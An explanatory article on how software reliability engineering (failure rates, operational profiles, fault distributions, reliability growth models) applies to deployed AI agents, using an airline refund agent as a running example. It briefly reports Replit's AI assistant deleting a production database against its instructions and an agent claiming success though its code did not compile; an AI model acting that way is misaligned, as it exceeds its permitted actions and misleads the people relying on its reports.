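# What Software Defect and Outage Data Predict About Failures of Deployed AI Agents

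## What counts as a failure in software, and what is different about an AI agent?

Software reliability engineering is the study of how often programs fail in use and how to predict those failures. The field dates from the early 1970s, when Jelinski and Moranda, and separately Shooman, published the first statistical models of software failure. Engineers at telephone companies, computer makers and space agencies have since logged failures in many systems. They use the models to estimate, for instance, how much more testing a program needs before it fails rarely enough to be released.

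An AI agent is a language model together with the code, tools and permissions that let it act, so it can change a file or pay out money as well as write text. The older results on software failures rest on assumptions about what a failure is and where failures come from. Several of those assumptions fit agents less well than they fit other software, even though agents also run on ordinary computers.

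### The basic terms

A failure occurs when a system does not do what its user needs. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, defines failure by the user's perception that the expected service has stopped. A fault is the flaw that causes a failure, and programmers usually call it a bug or a defect. For example, an airline's refund program, with no AI in it, might get its date arithmetic wrong on 29 February and wrongly refuse a refund. The bad line of code is the fault, and the wrongful refusal is the failure. In the terms of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, the fault is dormant between leap days and becomes active on 29 February.

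Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification but the specification describes the job badly. If the airline's written rules omit cancelled flights, a program that follows them exactly and turns away customers whose flights were cancelled has still failed. This kind of failure will probably matter more for agents, whose specification is often a few paragraphs of English.

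The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operation, so two failures in 1,000 hours is a rate of 0.002 per hour. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. For a program that has run for a week without failing, it is the chance of failing in the next minute. Mean time to failure is the average operating time before the next failure. If the hazard rate stays constant at λ, the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. A rate of 0.002 per hour therefore gives a mean of 500 hours, but the chance of running for 500 hours without a failure is only about 37%.

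In a handbook chapter, Lyu describes a military system that had to average at least 100 hours between failures. The mean time to failure calculated from hardware alone was 125.9 hours. But two of the subsystems ran software with a predicted 2.52 failures per hour of execution each, and when the engineers included those failures, the mean fell to 11.9 minutes.

Failures per hour is a poor measure for a system that waits for requests and then acts. The usual measure for such a system is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives the example of nuclear reactor protection systems, some of which must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Flight control software in airliners runs continuously, so its requirement is a rate of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion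 hours.

The last term is the operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in use, with their frequencies. For the refund program it might be 80% cancellations, 15% date changes and 5% bereavement fares. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes out how the profile enters the calculation:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

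The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is x's share of use, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. Two airlines can run identical code and have different failure rates because P(x) differs between them. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of the questions in use are like the first set and 20% are like the second, the model fails about 16% of the time. If those shares are reversed, the same model fails about 38% of the time.

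### Why a deterministic program needs probabilities

F(x) in that formula is fixed. A conventional program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault, and a program without faults never fails. Unlike a disk drive, which wears out at an unpredictable time, code does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini note that newcomers often ask, reasonably, why probability applies to software failures at all.

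They answer that the link from a triggering input to a failure is deterministic, but the people who run the program do not know which inputs are the triggering ones (if they did, they would fix the fault), or which inputs will arrive and when. Failures therefore occur unpredictably as inputs trigger different faults, and probability is the only way to express how much confidence the program deserves. Zhao also distinguishes ignorance about the program from uncertainty about its future use.

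Lyu describes each fault as having a "fail set", the collection of input states that trigger it. How often a fault causes failures depends on the size of its fail set and how often users' inputs fall within it. The program's failure rate is the sum of the contributions from all its faults. A change in the operational profile therefore changes the failure rate, even if the code stays the same.

The argument justifies treating failures as random. Many of the models also assume that failures are independent of one another, which the argument alone does not justify. Lyu defends independence by arguing that faults are both introduced and triggered haphazardly, and he points to failure data from 15 projects in which Musa found no significant correlation. The assumption can still fail, as with the leap-day fault, which would affect every refund on the same morning.

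### The parts of an agent, and one refund

Suppose the airline replaces its refund program with an agent, and a customer asks for a refund on an order. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, assembles the model's input: the airline's policy, the conversation so far, and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs that tool and returns the result, and the model then outputs either a refusal or a call to the payment tool with an amount. Permissions determine whether the payment goes through.

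Any of the four parts can cause this task to fail. The model may misread the policy or get the sum wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a simulated airline service desk and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all of them. The scaffold may cut the relevant paragraph of policy out of a long conversation, or retry a payment call that seemed to time out and pay the customer twice. Among the tools, the booking database may start returning dates in a new format after an update. Most of the models in that study coped well with such changes and with deliberately broken tool calls, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

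Permissions fail by allowing too much. The airline may want a supervisor to approve any refund above $500. If that rule exists only in the model's instructions, nothing stops the payment when the model fails to apply it. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

A flaw in the scaffold, a tool or a permission setting is a fault in the usual software sense, and an engineer can find it and change it. The model fits the existing vocabulary least well, partly because it can give different answers to the same input.

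### The same request on another run

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate for the next one. The software normally draws the next token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token.

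That should make the output repeatable, but often it doesn't, because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can be enough to swap them. The model then continues from a different text, and in an agent, what it writes next may include the decision to pay.

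*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this happening on a small scale. The open model Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt with no random sampling, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged from the original at the 58th token, while the other three batches reproduced it exactly. A test of one prompt can show that the effect exists but not how common it is. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers could also diverge in agent episodes where every request went to the server alone, depending on whether the server reused its stored work on the conversation or recomputed it. Agents constantly encounter this condition because they resend a growing conversation at every step.

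For whole tasks, Rabanser and colleagues measured the variation by running each one five times, at temperature zero for the models that allow it. If p is the share of runs that succeed, they score the task's consistency as (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. The refund approved three times in five scores 0.04. Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. An agent that handles the same 60% of tasks on every run scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on each task scores 0.04. The airline could learn where the first agent fails and send those cases to staff, but it could not do this with the second. Consistency was low across all the models tested, which date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

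Zhao's formula still applies, except that F(x) becomes a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. Chance now affects both which request arrives and what the agent does with it. Littlewood and Strigini count the state of the system and the timing of events as part of the input, so the other customers' requests in the batch would be input too. By that definition, nothing fundamental has changed, which seems right in principle but is not much help to an engineer who has to repair a failure. With a conventional program, she repeats the failing input, changes the code and repeats the input to check the repair. But an agent that fails a refund request two times in five will pass a single retest 60% of the time with no repair, and it must pass six in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (0.6⁶ is just under 5%).

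Engineers can rewrite the arithmetic routines so that batching doesn't affect the output, which removes one source of variation. The original uncertainty would remain, because customers phrase the same request in many ways. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points when only the formatting of the prompt changed.

### Five assumptions behind the older results

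Many assumptions of the models that Lyu surveys are explicit, such as that repairs introduce no new faults and that future use resembles the use that produced the data. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) adds practical conditions about reporting failures and measuring how much the software is used. Most results in the field depend on five assumptions. Ordinary software meets none of them perfectly, so the important question is how much further agents depart from them.

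1. The system stays the same between changes. Musa and Ackerman's simplest model, in which failures accumulate in proportion to running time, suits software such as the code built into a computer terminal, which nobody alters after installation. An agent may break this assumption because the company that supplies the model can change the model, its filters or its servers while the airline changes nothing.

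2. A failure traces to a fault that someone can remove. Reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as faults are found and removed, depends on this. A wrong decision by a model may have no single line behind it to correct. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) goes further and treats traceable causes as a premise that agents break outright, which is too sweeping for faults in the scaffold or the tools.

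3. Use is stable. A failure rate measured under one operational profile predicts the future only if the profile holds. An agent accepts any request that a person can put into words, so its users may keep bringing it new kinds of work.

4. People notice failures. Musa and Ackerman wanted suppliers to encourage customers to report every failure, minor ones included. An agent can pay out the wrong amount and confirm it in a polite, well-written message, a silent failure that gives the customer no reason to complain.

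5. Somebody knows the exposure, meaning the amount of use by which to divide the failures. Musa and Ackerman suggested building usage meters into products. With an agent it is unclear what the meter should count. Zhao's customer-support example treats a whole billing dispute as one demand, however many messages it takes, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts one complete input to the workflow. If an agent fails once in 100 conversations of 20 messages each, its failure rate is 1% per conversation or 0.05% per message.

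## Do agents have defects that can be counted?

To count faults, engineers need to locate each one. When a test of telephone exchange software fails at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, engineers write a trouble report and address it to a module, a self-contained unit of the program. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) turned these reports into a count in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*. A failure with causes in several places produced one report for each place. The researchers removed duplicate reports where one fault had caused several failures, then kept only the reports that called for a correction to the source code. Dividing such a count by the size of the code, normally in thousands of lines, gives the fault density.

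If the airline applied the same rules to its refund agent, it would count a scaffold fault that pays customers twice, but it would count a wrong refusal by the model only if there was source code to correct.

### Where the faults were in telephone software

*Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) used two releases of a telephone switching system to test common beliefs about faults. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three projects for consumer telecommunications products. Galinac Grbac and colleagues then repeated it on five releases of Ericsson's mobile switching centre.

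The table below uses figures Galinac Grbac and colleagues compiled for all three studies. The "worst fifth" is the 20% of modules with the most pre-release faults. The last column gives pre-release faults per thousand lines of code.

| System | Modules | Faults | Share of faults in the worst fifth | Share of code in the worst fifth | Fault density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching system, release 1 | 140 | 1,669 | 60% | 30% | 6.09 |
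| Switching system, release 2 | 246 | 3,646 | about 60% | about 30% | 5.97 |
| Consumer project 1 | 45 | 1,558 | 63% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Consumer project 2 | 90 | 4,045 | 70% | 25% | 1.70 |
| Consumer project 3 | 90 | 2,419 | 70% | 39% | 0.60 |
| Mobile switching centre, release 1 | 302 | 5,369 | 67% | 32% | 2.41 |
| Mobile switching centre, release 2 | 179 | 3,563 | 66% | 28% | 1.70 |
| Mobile switching centre, release 3 | 216 | 4,025 | 78% | 23% | 1.06 |
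| Mobile switching centre, release 4 | 71 | 1,523 | 63% | 26% | 2.32 |
| Mobile switching centre, release 5 | 71 | 4,037 | 80% | 23% | 3.47 |

Faults were concentrated in every case, much more than chance would produce. If 1,669 faults fell at random on 140 modules of equal size, the worst fifth of the modules would hold about 28% of them. Module size doesn't explain the concentration either. In the last release of the mobile switching centre, the worst fifth held 80% of the faults but only 23% of the code, so its fault density was about 13 times that of the rest.

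Faults found after release were concentrated too. In the original study, a tenth of the modules accounted for all of them in one release and 80% in the other. The worst fifth of modules held 80–88% in the 2007 replication and 58–81% in the 2013 replication. The teams counted somewhat different faults, however. Fenton and Ohlsson included those from the first year of operation, whereas Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only those from tests at customers' sites.

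All three teams concluded that similar environments produce similar fault densities, which is true only loosely. Densities before release differ by a factor of ten across the table, though by little more than three within any one study. After release they ranged from 0.03 to 0.83 faults per thousand lines, a factor of nearly 28, and some of that spread must come from different ways of counting. A manager could use last year's density to make a rough guess about the next release of the same product, but it would be a poor guide to anyone else's product.

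The two replications gave little support to the belief that longer modules have more faults. The correlation between a module's number of lines and its number of faults ranged from 0.05 to 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that faults rise exactly in line with length. Even at 0.62, length explains only about 38% of the variation in faults (0.62²), and most of the correlations were far lower.

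It is less clear whether modules with many faults in testing also have many after release. In the two releases that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. That share was only 13–36% in the 2007 replication and 2–26% in the 2013 one, so in those systems the modules with many faults before release usually had faults afterwards too.

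Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, suggest that testing effort, which the original study had no data on, could explain its result. Thorough testing finds many of a module's faults and leaves few behind, while a module with few recorded faults may have been poorly tested. They argue that a high fault density before release is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor quality. A similar doubt applies to fault counts for agent software, because more people look for faults in popular projects.

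These three studies all come from one industry, and two of them from one company. Galinac Grbac and colleagues also list results from open-source projects, where the worst fifth of files or packages held between 60% and 82% of the faults. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a blog post on software engineering data, describes a study of 100 GitHub projects in which Walkinshaw and Minku found that the popular "80/20 rule" held only loosely. The post suggests that usage could explain the concentration, since users run some parts of a program far more often than others and report the faults they find. Two AI agents that reanalysed some of the projects for the post found at most a mild link between a file's function and its faults, but the data lacked the age of each file and so could not settle the question.

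### Why a fault count does not give a failure rate

Even a complete list of a program's faults would not show how often the program fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 analysis of software problems at IBM. Fenton and Neil summarise it as showing that a small proportion of the hidden faults caused most of the failures in operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the figure usually quoted from this work, which is that about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

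Five thousand machines running for one year add up to 5,000 years of execution, so a software company with many customers can learn about faults that almost none of those customers will ever encounter.

Suppose one program has ten faults and each causes a failure once a year. A second program has a hundred faults, and each causes a failure once in 5,000 years. Adding up the rates gives:

- first program: 10 × 1 = 10 failures a year
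- second program: 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, or one every 50 years

The second program has ten times as many faults as the first but fails 500 times less often. If one program had both sets of faults, removing all 100 rare ones, 91% of the total, would only reduce failures from 10.02 a year to 10. Removing a single frequent fault would reduce them to 9.02.

In general, the failure rate of a program with n faults is n times their average rate. Neither a fault count nor fault density, which is n divided by the size of the code, gives that average. IBM's customers had to decide whether to install every fix in advance. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a few high-rate defects that turned up early, and that a fix could introduce new errors.

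Some mistakes in a program can cause far more failures than others. An earlier post on the same blog describes a smaller case, in which Nagel and Skrivan tracked down each coding mistake in a set of programs written to a single specification. One mistake caused around 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused 16%. Other mistakes became important only after those two had been fixed.

This result should carry over to the ordinary code in an agent, where some bugs also have common triggers and others rare ones. It is a reason to be careful with headlines about how many bugs an agent framework has.

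### The faults in 40 agent projects

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied fault reports from public software projects for building and running agents. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects associated with "AI agents". They kept the 82 that were active as of June 2025 and had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Limiting the set to Python projects left 47, and a manual check left 40.

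The researchers then collected closed issues and merged pull requests (changes that maintainers have accepted into a project's code). A keyword search returned 24,193 items, and exclusions reduced these to 19,947. The language model GPT-4.1 then separated faults from other items, such as feature requests, leaving 13,602.

The total is imprecise. GPT-4.1 was right on 83% of the 68 items that the researchers had labelled by hand. Because the pool contains both issues and pull requests, a fault might appear twice, once as a report and once as its repair. The study also does not divide the total by lines of code or hours of use, so it gives neither a fault density nor a failure rate.

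Shah and colleagues randomly sampled 385 items for close reading, in proportion to project type: 234 from frameworks, 75 from libraries, 39 from tools and 37 from applications. Two of them read the sample in batches of 25, developing categories as they went and meeting after each batch to settle disagreements. They ended with 34 types of fault in 14 categories, which they grouped under four parts of an agent. The counts they give for the four parts add up to 370, 15 fewer than the number of items sampled.

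| Part of the agent | Faults | Largest category | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) | A framework counted GPT-4o's tokens wrongly |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) | A program crashed when a method returned nothing instead of a set of values |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Use of files, storage and databases (21) | A search failed because of a wrong database setting |
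| Infrastructure | 155 | Software dependencies (72) | An agent framework would not install with the user's version of Python |

The faults labeled "reasoning and control" are all in the scaffold, not in the model's reasoning. The largest category has 48 faults in the code that connects the agent to the model, such as a wrong setting or an outdated way of calling the model. The other 38 are in the agent's control loop. In one of these, the agent could not stop because the logic for ending a run was wrong.

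The root causes are also mostly familiar from other software. Shah and colleagues give causes for 361 faults:

- Mismatched data formats caused 101 (28.0%). One component passed on data in a form that another did not expect.
- Changes in outside software that the project depended on caused 79 (21.9%).
- Difficulty keeping track of the agent's state, such as its memory and the results of earlier steps, caused 51 (14.1%).
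- Changes in how a model supplier's interface worked caused 42 (11.6%). After one update to OpenAI's client software, for instance, requests failed because they included a time-limit setting that it no longer supported.
- Poor handling of errors as they passed between components caused 29 (8.0%).
- Seven smaller causes, including missing passwords and outdated documentation, account for the other 59 (16.3%).

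As the researchers classified them, the 12 causes all lie in software or its surroundings, and none is a wrong decision by the model. Some of the format mismatches must have started with a model writing its output in the wrong format, but the study doesn't separate these from mismatches between two pieces of ordinary code.

The way the study collected its data would leave out most failures caused by models, so its results don't show that such failures are rare. Merged pull requests record problems that somebody solved by changing the project's files, and the maintainers of a framework cannot change a commercial model that misreads a fare rule. The researchers also treated irreproducible reports as noise, and a model that fails on two runs in five can easily lead to such a report. Only about a tenth of the sample came from applications, the kind of project closest to an agent doing a job for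 a customer.

Of the 145 developers who answered a survey about the categories, 84% said the categories covered the faults they had met. But one pointed to the gap, writing that in many failures the model's output "looks correct but is logically wrong". Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports success although its code does not compile. The only related entry in their list of symptoms is "agent behaviour anomalies", such as repeated steps or ignored instructions. It accounts for 24 of the 352 symptoms they recorded, and they traced half of those 24 to the handling of the agent's state.

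The mix of failures a study finds depends on which reports it accepts. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who ran or adapted open language models on their own machines. These systems were not agents. The study included any confirmed failure, whether or not a code change had fixed it. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, and 33.9% were incorrect behaviour, such as incoherent or endlessly repeated text. Most of the causes were still outside the model, with 45.7% in the computing environment and 25.4% in users' settings. Some of the incorrect behaviour came from faults in the tokenizer, the ordinary code that splits text into tokens. Incorrect behaviour is probably underreported compared with crashes, because people may never notice a plausible wrong answer.

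Adams's point about rates also applies to the agent faults. Of the 352 symptoms that Shah and colleagues recorded, 60 were errors in building or installing the software. If an airline's agent fails to install, engineers have a problem to fix, but the agent has not yet affected any customers. If the agent persistently misread the policy on bereavement fares, that would add nothing to the fault count but could affect customers every day.

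### What could replace the module

Faults in an agent's scaffold and tools can be counted as they are in other software, because each fault has a location in the code. The code and history of agent frameworks are public, so someone could repeat Fenton and Ohlsson's analysis on them by counting the repairs to each file. Shah and colleagues sorted faults by type instead, which cannot test in the same way whether faults are concentrated. Three of their 14 categories hold nearly half the faults, but that share depends on how broadly the researchers drew each category. The faults in a scaffold are probably concentrated in a few files, because a scaffold is ordinary code. A fault density borrowed from telephone software would be much less reliable than this prediction, because densities varied widely even within telecommunications.

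A model has no comparable parts. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and an engineer usually cannot tell which of them caused a wrong refusal. She can still count failures and ask where in the agent's work they occur. It is probably most natural to group them by type of task, because the operational profile already divides use this way.

Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests, in the same mix as the old refund program. The failure probabilities here are invented.

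| Task type | Requests | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Date changes | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |
| Bereavement fares | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.6% | 260 |

Bereavement fares account for 5% of the requests and 58% of the failures. The airline would cut the agent's failures from 260 to 110 by sending these requests to staff, and it wouldn't need to know why the model gets them wrong.

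If every type of request failed 2.6% of the time, cancellations would account for 208 of the 260 failures, simply because most requests are cancellations. Fenton and Ohlsson had to check for the same effect when they asked whether the faulty modules were just the largest ones. For an agent, a request type's share of all requests takes the place of a module's share of the code.

In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, but this would be evidence that failures are concentrated in payments only if payments went wrong more often than expected from their share of the work. The low consistency they measured means that failures are spread over many individual tasks rather than confined to a fixed set of impossible ones. Reliability could still differ greatly between types of task, and an agent might be unpredictable on every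 bereavement request but nearly perfect on cancellations.

A module exists before anyone looks for its faults, but an engineer may define task types after reading the failures and draw the boundaries so that one type looks terrible. To avoid this, she could define the types in advance and check whether the worst ones in one month are also the worst in the next. The telephone studies made a similar comparison of modules before and after release, and in the original system the worst modules before release were not the worst after it.

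Tools are easier to define. The scaffold has a list of them and can log every call, so the engineer knows how often the agent used each one and how often a call failed. But a failure that appears in a tool may have begun elsewhere. If the model misreads the policy and asks for a payment of $900 instead of $90, the payment tool will work correctly. Only 9 of the 352 symptoms in the 40 projects were errors in calling a tool, and Shah and colleagues found that faults introduced in early steps often surfaced later as general runtime errors.

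Permissions are most useful for studying the damage that failures cause. An agent that can only read bookings may give a customer wrong information, while one that can issue refunds may also lose the airline money. Counting failures by the permission involved would show which permissions to withdraw or put behind a supervisor's approval. As with tasks, the engineer would need to know how often the agent used each permission without trouble, because a rarely used permission could have few failures in total and still carry the highest risk per use.

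To compare these units, a company would need a record of every task, including the successful ones, with its type, the tools and permissions the agent used, and a reliable judgement of the outcome. It would also need many failures; the telephone studies had at least 1,500 faults for each system. If an agent failed only 20 times across 20 equally common types of task, about half the failures would fall in the worst four types by chance, even if the agent were equally reliable on all of them.

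## Do agents become more reliable as their failures are fixed?

Programmers normally expect a program to fail less often as they repair it. To forecast this improvement with a reliability growth model, engineers record when each failure occurs, fit a curve to those times, and use it to estimate how often the program fails now and will fail after more testing. The standard models assume that repairs work, which is roughly true for ordinary code but much less so for a language model's mistakes.

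### Three growth models

In Jelinski and Moranda's model of 1972, a program starts with N faults, and each causes failures at the same rate, φ. When a fault causes its first failure, engineers remove it completely and introduce no new one. After k repairs, N − k faults remain, so:

hazard rate after k repairs = φ × (N − k)

If a program has 100 faults and each causes 0.02 failures per day, the program fails twice a day on average at first. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.02, so the program fails once a day on average after 50 repairs and never after 100.

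Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 describes the same process as a smooth curve over time. A fault with rate b has caused no failure by time t with probability e^(−bt), so engineers expect to have found the remaining share, 1 − e^(−bt), of the faults. If there are a faults in total, the expected number of failures by time t is:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt). With a = 100 and b = 0.02 per day again, bt is 1 by day 50 and e^(−1) is 0.37, so engineers expect to have found 63 faults. The other 37 each cause failures at a rate of 0.02 per day, for a total of 0.74 failures a day. Another 50 days of testing would find only 23 more faults and lower the rate to 0.27 failures a day.

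Both models give every fault the same rate, which the IBM data contradict. Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 lets later repairs help less. Each repair lowers the failure rate by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, and the expected number of failures follows a logarithm:

m(t) = γ ln(1 + βt)

The failure rate after t days is γβ/(1 + βt). With γ = 73.8 and β = 0.0271 per day, this program also starts at two failures a day and reaches 63 failures by day 50. Its first repair lowers the daily rate by 0.027, but the 63rd lowers it by only 0.012.

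| Day | Goel-Okumoto: failures so far | Goel-Okumoto: failures per day | Musa-Okumoto: failures so far | Musa-Okumoto: failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63 | 0.74 | 63 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 86 | 0.27 | 97 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 98 | 0.04 | 137 | 0.31 |

An engineer on day 50 could not easily tell which curve her program was following. But by day 200, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts a failure every 27 days and the Musa-Okumoto model one every three days.

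*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) describes a test in which Keiller and Miller fitted six families of curve to the early failures of 20 programs and then predicted the later ones. Many of the models gave useful predictions where only moderate reliability was needed, but Keiller and Miller could not strongly recommend any one of them. They also noted that nobody had shown statistical fitting to be better than drawing a curve by eye.

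Miller proved that if use is random and steady, and each repair is immediate and perfect, the failure rate must fall, but more and more slowly. Almost any curve with this general shape can occur, so he saw no justification for relying on a single formula.

### Diminishing returns from testing

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the slowdown in a command and control system. Engineers repaired the system after each failure in testing, and a growth model then estimated its current mean time to failure. The times in the table are in units of program execution time.

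| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, while mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern consistently in their other work. Their explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less.

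If each fault is perfectly repaired the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate has an upper limit that falls over time. A fault with rate λ remains in the program at time t with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. That contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever the rates of the individual faults. For 100 faults, the limit is 0.74 failures a day after 50 days and 0.074 after 500. The limit is no longer guaranteed if repairs don't work or new faults keep arriving.

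### Imperfect repairs

Most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average out the effects of bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that it is fairly easy to allow for a repair that does nothing, but much harder to allow for one that introduces a new fault, because there is no limit to how much damage the new fault could do.

A simple version shows what is at stake. Suppose each repair removes its fault with probability p, and with probability r it adds a new fault of the same size. The number of faults then shrinks at the rate b(p − r) instead of b, and the failure rate becomes:

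failure rate at time t = abe^(−b(p − r)t)

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.2, the program from the earlier example still fails 1.21 times a day on day 50, compared with 0.74 under perfect repair. If p and r are equal, it keeps failing twice a day no matter how long the engineers work. Some large systems seem to have approached this state. Littlewood and Strigini, drawing on Adams's work at IBM, report that after a very long history of repairs, reliability levelled off because the next repair was as likely to do harm as good.

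Changes in other companies' software can also introduce faults. If they introduce one a week, the failure rate will settle at one a week even if every repair is perfect, because in the long run engineers can only remove faults as fast as they appear. This matters for agents because a third of the root causes that Shah and colleagues recorded were changes in outside software or in a model supplier's interface.

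### What a repair does to an agent

Growth models should work reasonably well for the ordinary code in an agent. For example, once a programmer corrects the retry logic that paid some of the airline's customers twice, that fault is gone. Growth models also suit limits that code enforces. If the payment tool itself blocks unapproved refunds above $500, the limit will hold however badly the agent reasons.

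A wrong decision by the model is harder to repair. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose treating retraining, policy changes and tighter controls as the repairs in a reliability growth model. This makes the mathematics usable, although the repairs are still imperfect.

The easiest repair is to change the agent's instructions. In the invented figures for the airline's agent, the agent failed on 80 cancellations, 30 date changes and 150 bereavement fares out of 10,000 requests. Suppose an engineer adds a paragraph explaining bereavement fares, and those failures fall by half to 75. If the longer instructions also raise the failure rate on cancellations from 1% to 2%, cancellation failures rise to 160 and total failures rise from 260 to 265. An engineer who retested only bereavement requests would miss the added cancellation failures and conclude that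 the repair had worked.

It is unclear how often this happens, but models are sensitive enough to wording for it to be a real risk. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning and compared agents' accuracy with their accuracy on the original wording. On the group's public scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. These tests reworded the user's request, and changing the standing instructions could have a larger or smaller effect.

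The example also shows a partial repair, since the paragraph on bereavement fares only lowered the chance of failure from 30% to 15%. The basic growth models don't include partial repairs. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, for instance, a fault is either present or gone. After a partial repair, the same kind of failure will keep coming back, and each return may look like a new problem.

Retraining changes the numbers inside the model, and many tasks share those numbers. Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Faddi and colleagues of a small image classifier, which is much simpler than an agent. Faddi's team attacked the classifier with altered images, retrained it repeatedly and fitted growth models to its mistakes. The growth models tracked the mistakes better when they included details such as the mix of attacks. However, the classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover as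 retraining went on, a pattern that a basic growth curve cannot represent.

### When the whole model changes

An airline may switch to a new model rather than wait for repairs to improve its current one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models in the first half of 2026, and the airline could have switched to one of them in an afternoon. The agent's failure record might then be a series of short reliability growth curves, each starting at the new model's failure rate.

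After the switch, repairs to the scaffold and tools would still hold, and the airline could replay its past failures to the new model as tests. Evidence about the old model's decisions would be much less useful. Pan and colleagues hold that reliability evidence is no longer valid when the model, the tools or the documents the system consults change. Littlewood and Strigini accept that confidence can carry over from one design to the next if the changes are small and well understood, but they note that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A company that buys a new model can't even list what changed.

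*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's utility offered to show that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, by running about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If it failed, one proposal was to repair the fault, treat the program as completely new and make it pass the same test from the beginning. The utility had volunteered the test and the licensing decision rested on other evidence, so this was never a licensing rule.

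The proposal sounds as strict as possible, because the program gets no credit for anything it did before the repair. Littlewood and Wright show that it can be too lenient. A failure early in the test is evidence that the program is poor, and starting again discards that evidence along with the good results. A program that may retake the test as often as it likes will also pass eventually by luck. In their calculation, which starts with no opinion about the program's quality, the length of the second test depends on when the first one failed:

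| First failure occurs on demand | Further demands the repaired program must pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Even these figures leave out the possibility that the repair adds a new fault.

The airline could not use this test as it stands, because an agent that fails 2.6% of the time would typically fail within the first 40 requests. But restarting the record after a change seems more appropriate for a new model than for the reactor software, because a repair to that software leaves nearly all of its code unchanged. Restarting may be too strict after a small change to the agent's instructions, though the airline would still need to retest the requests it didn't mean to affect.

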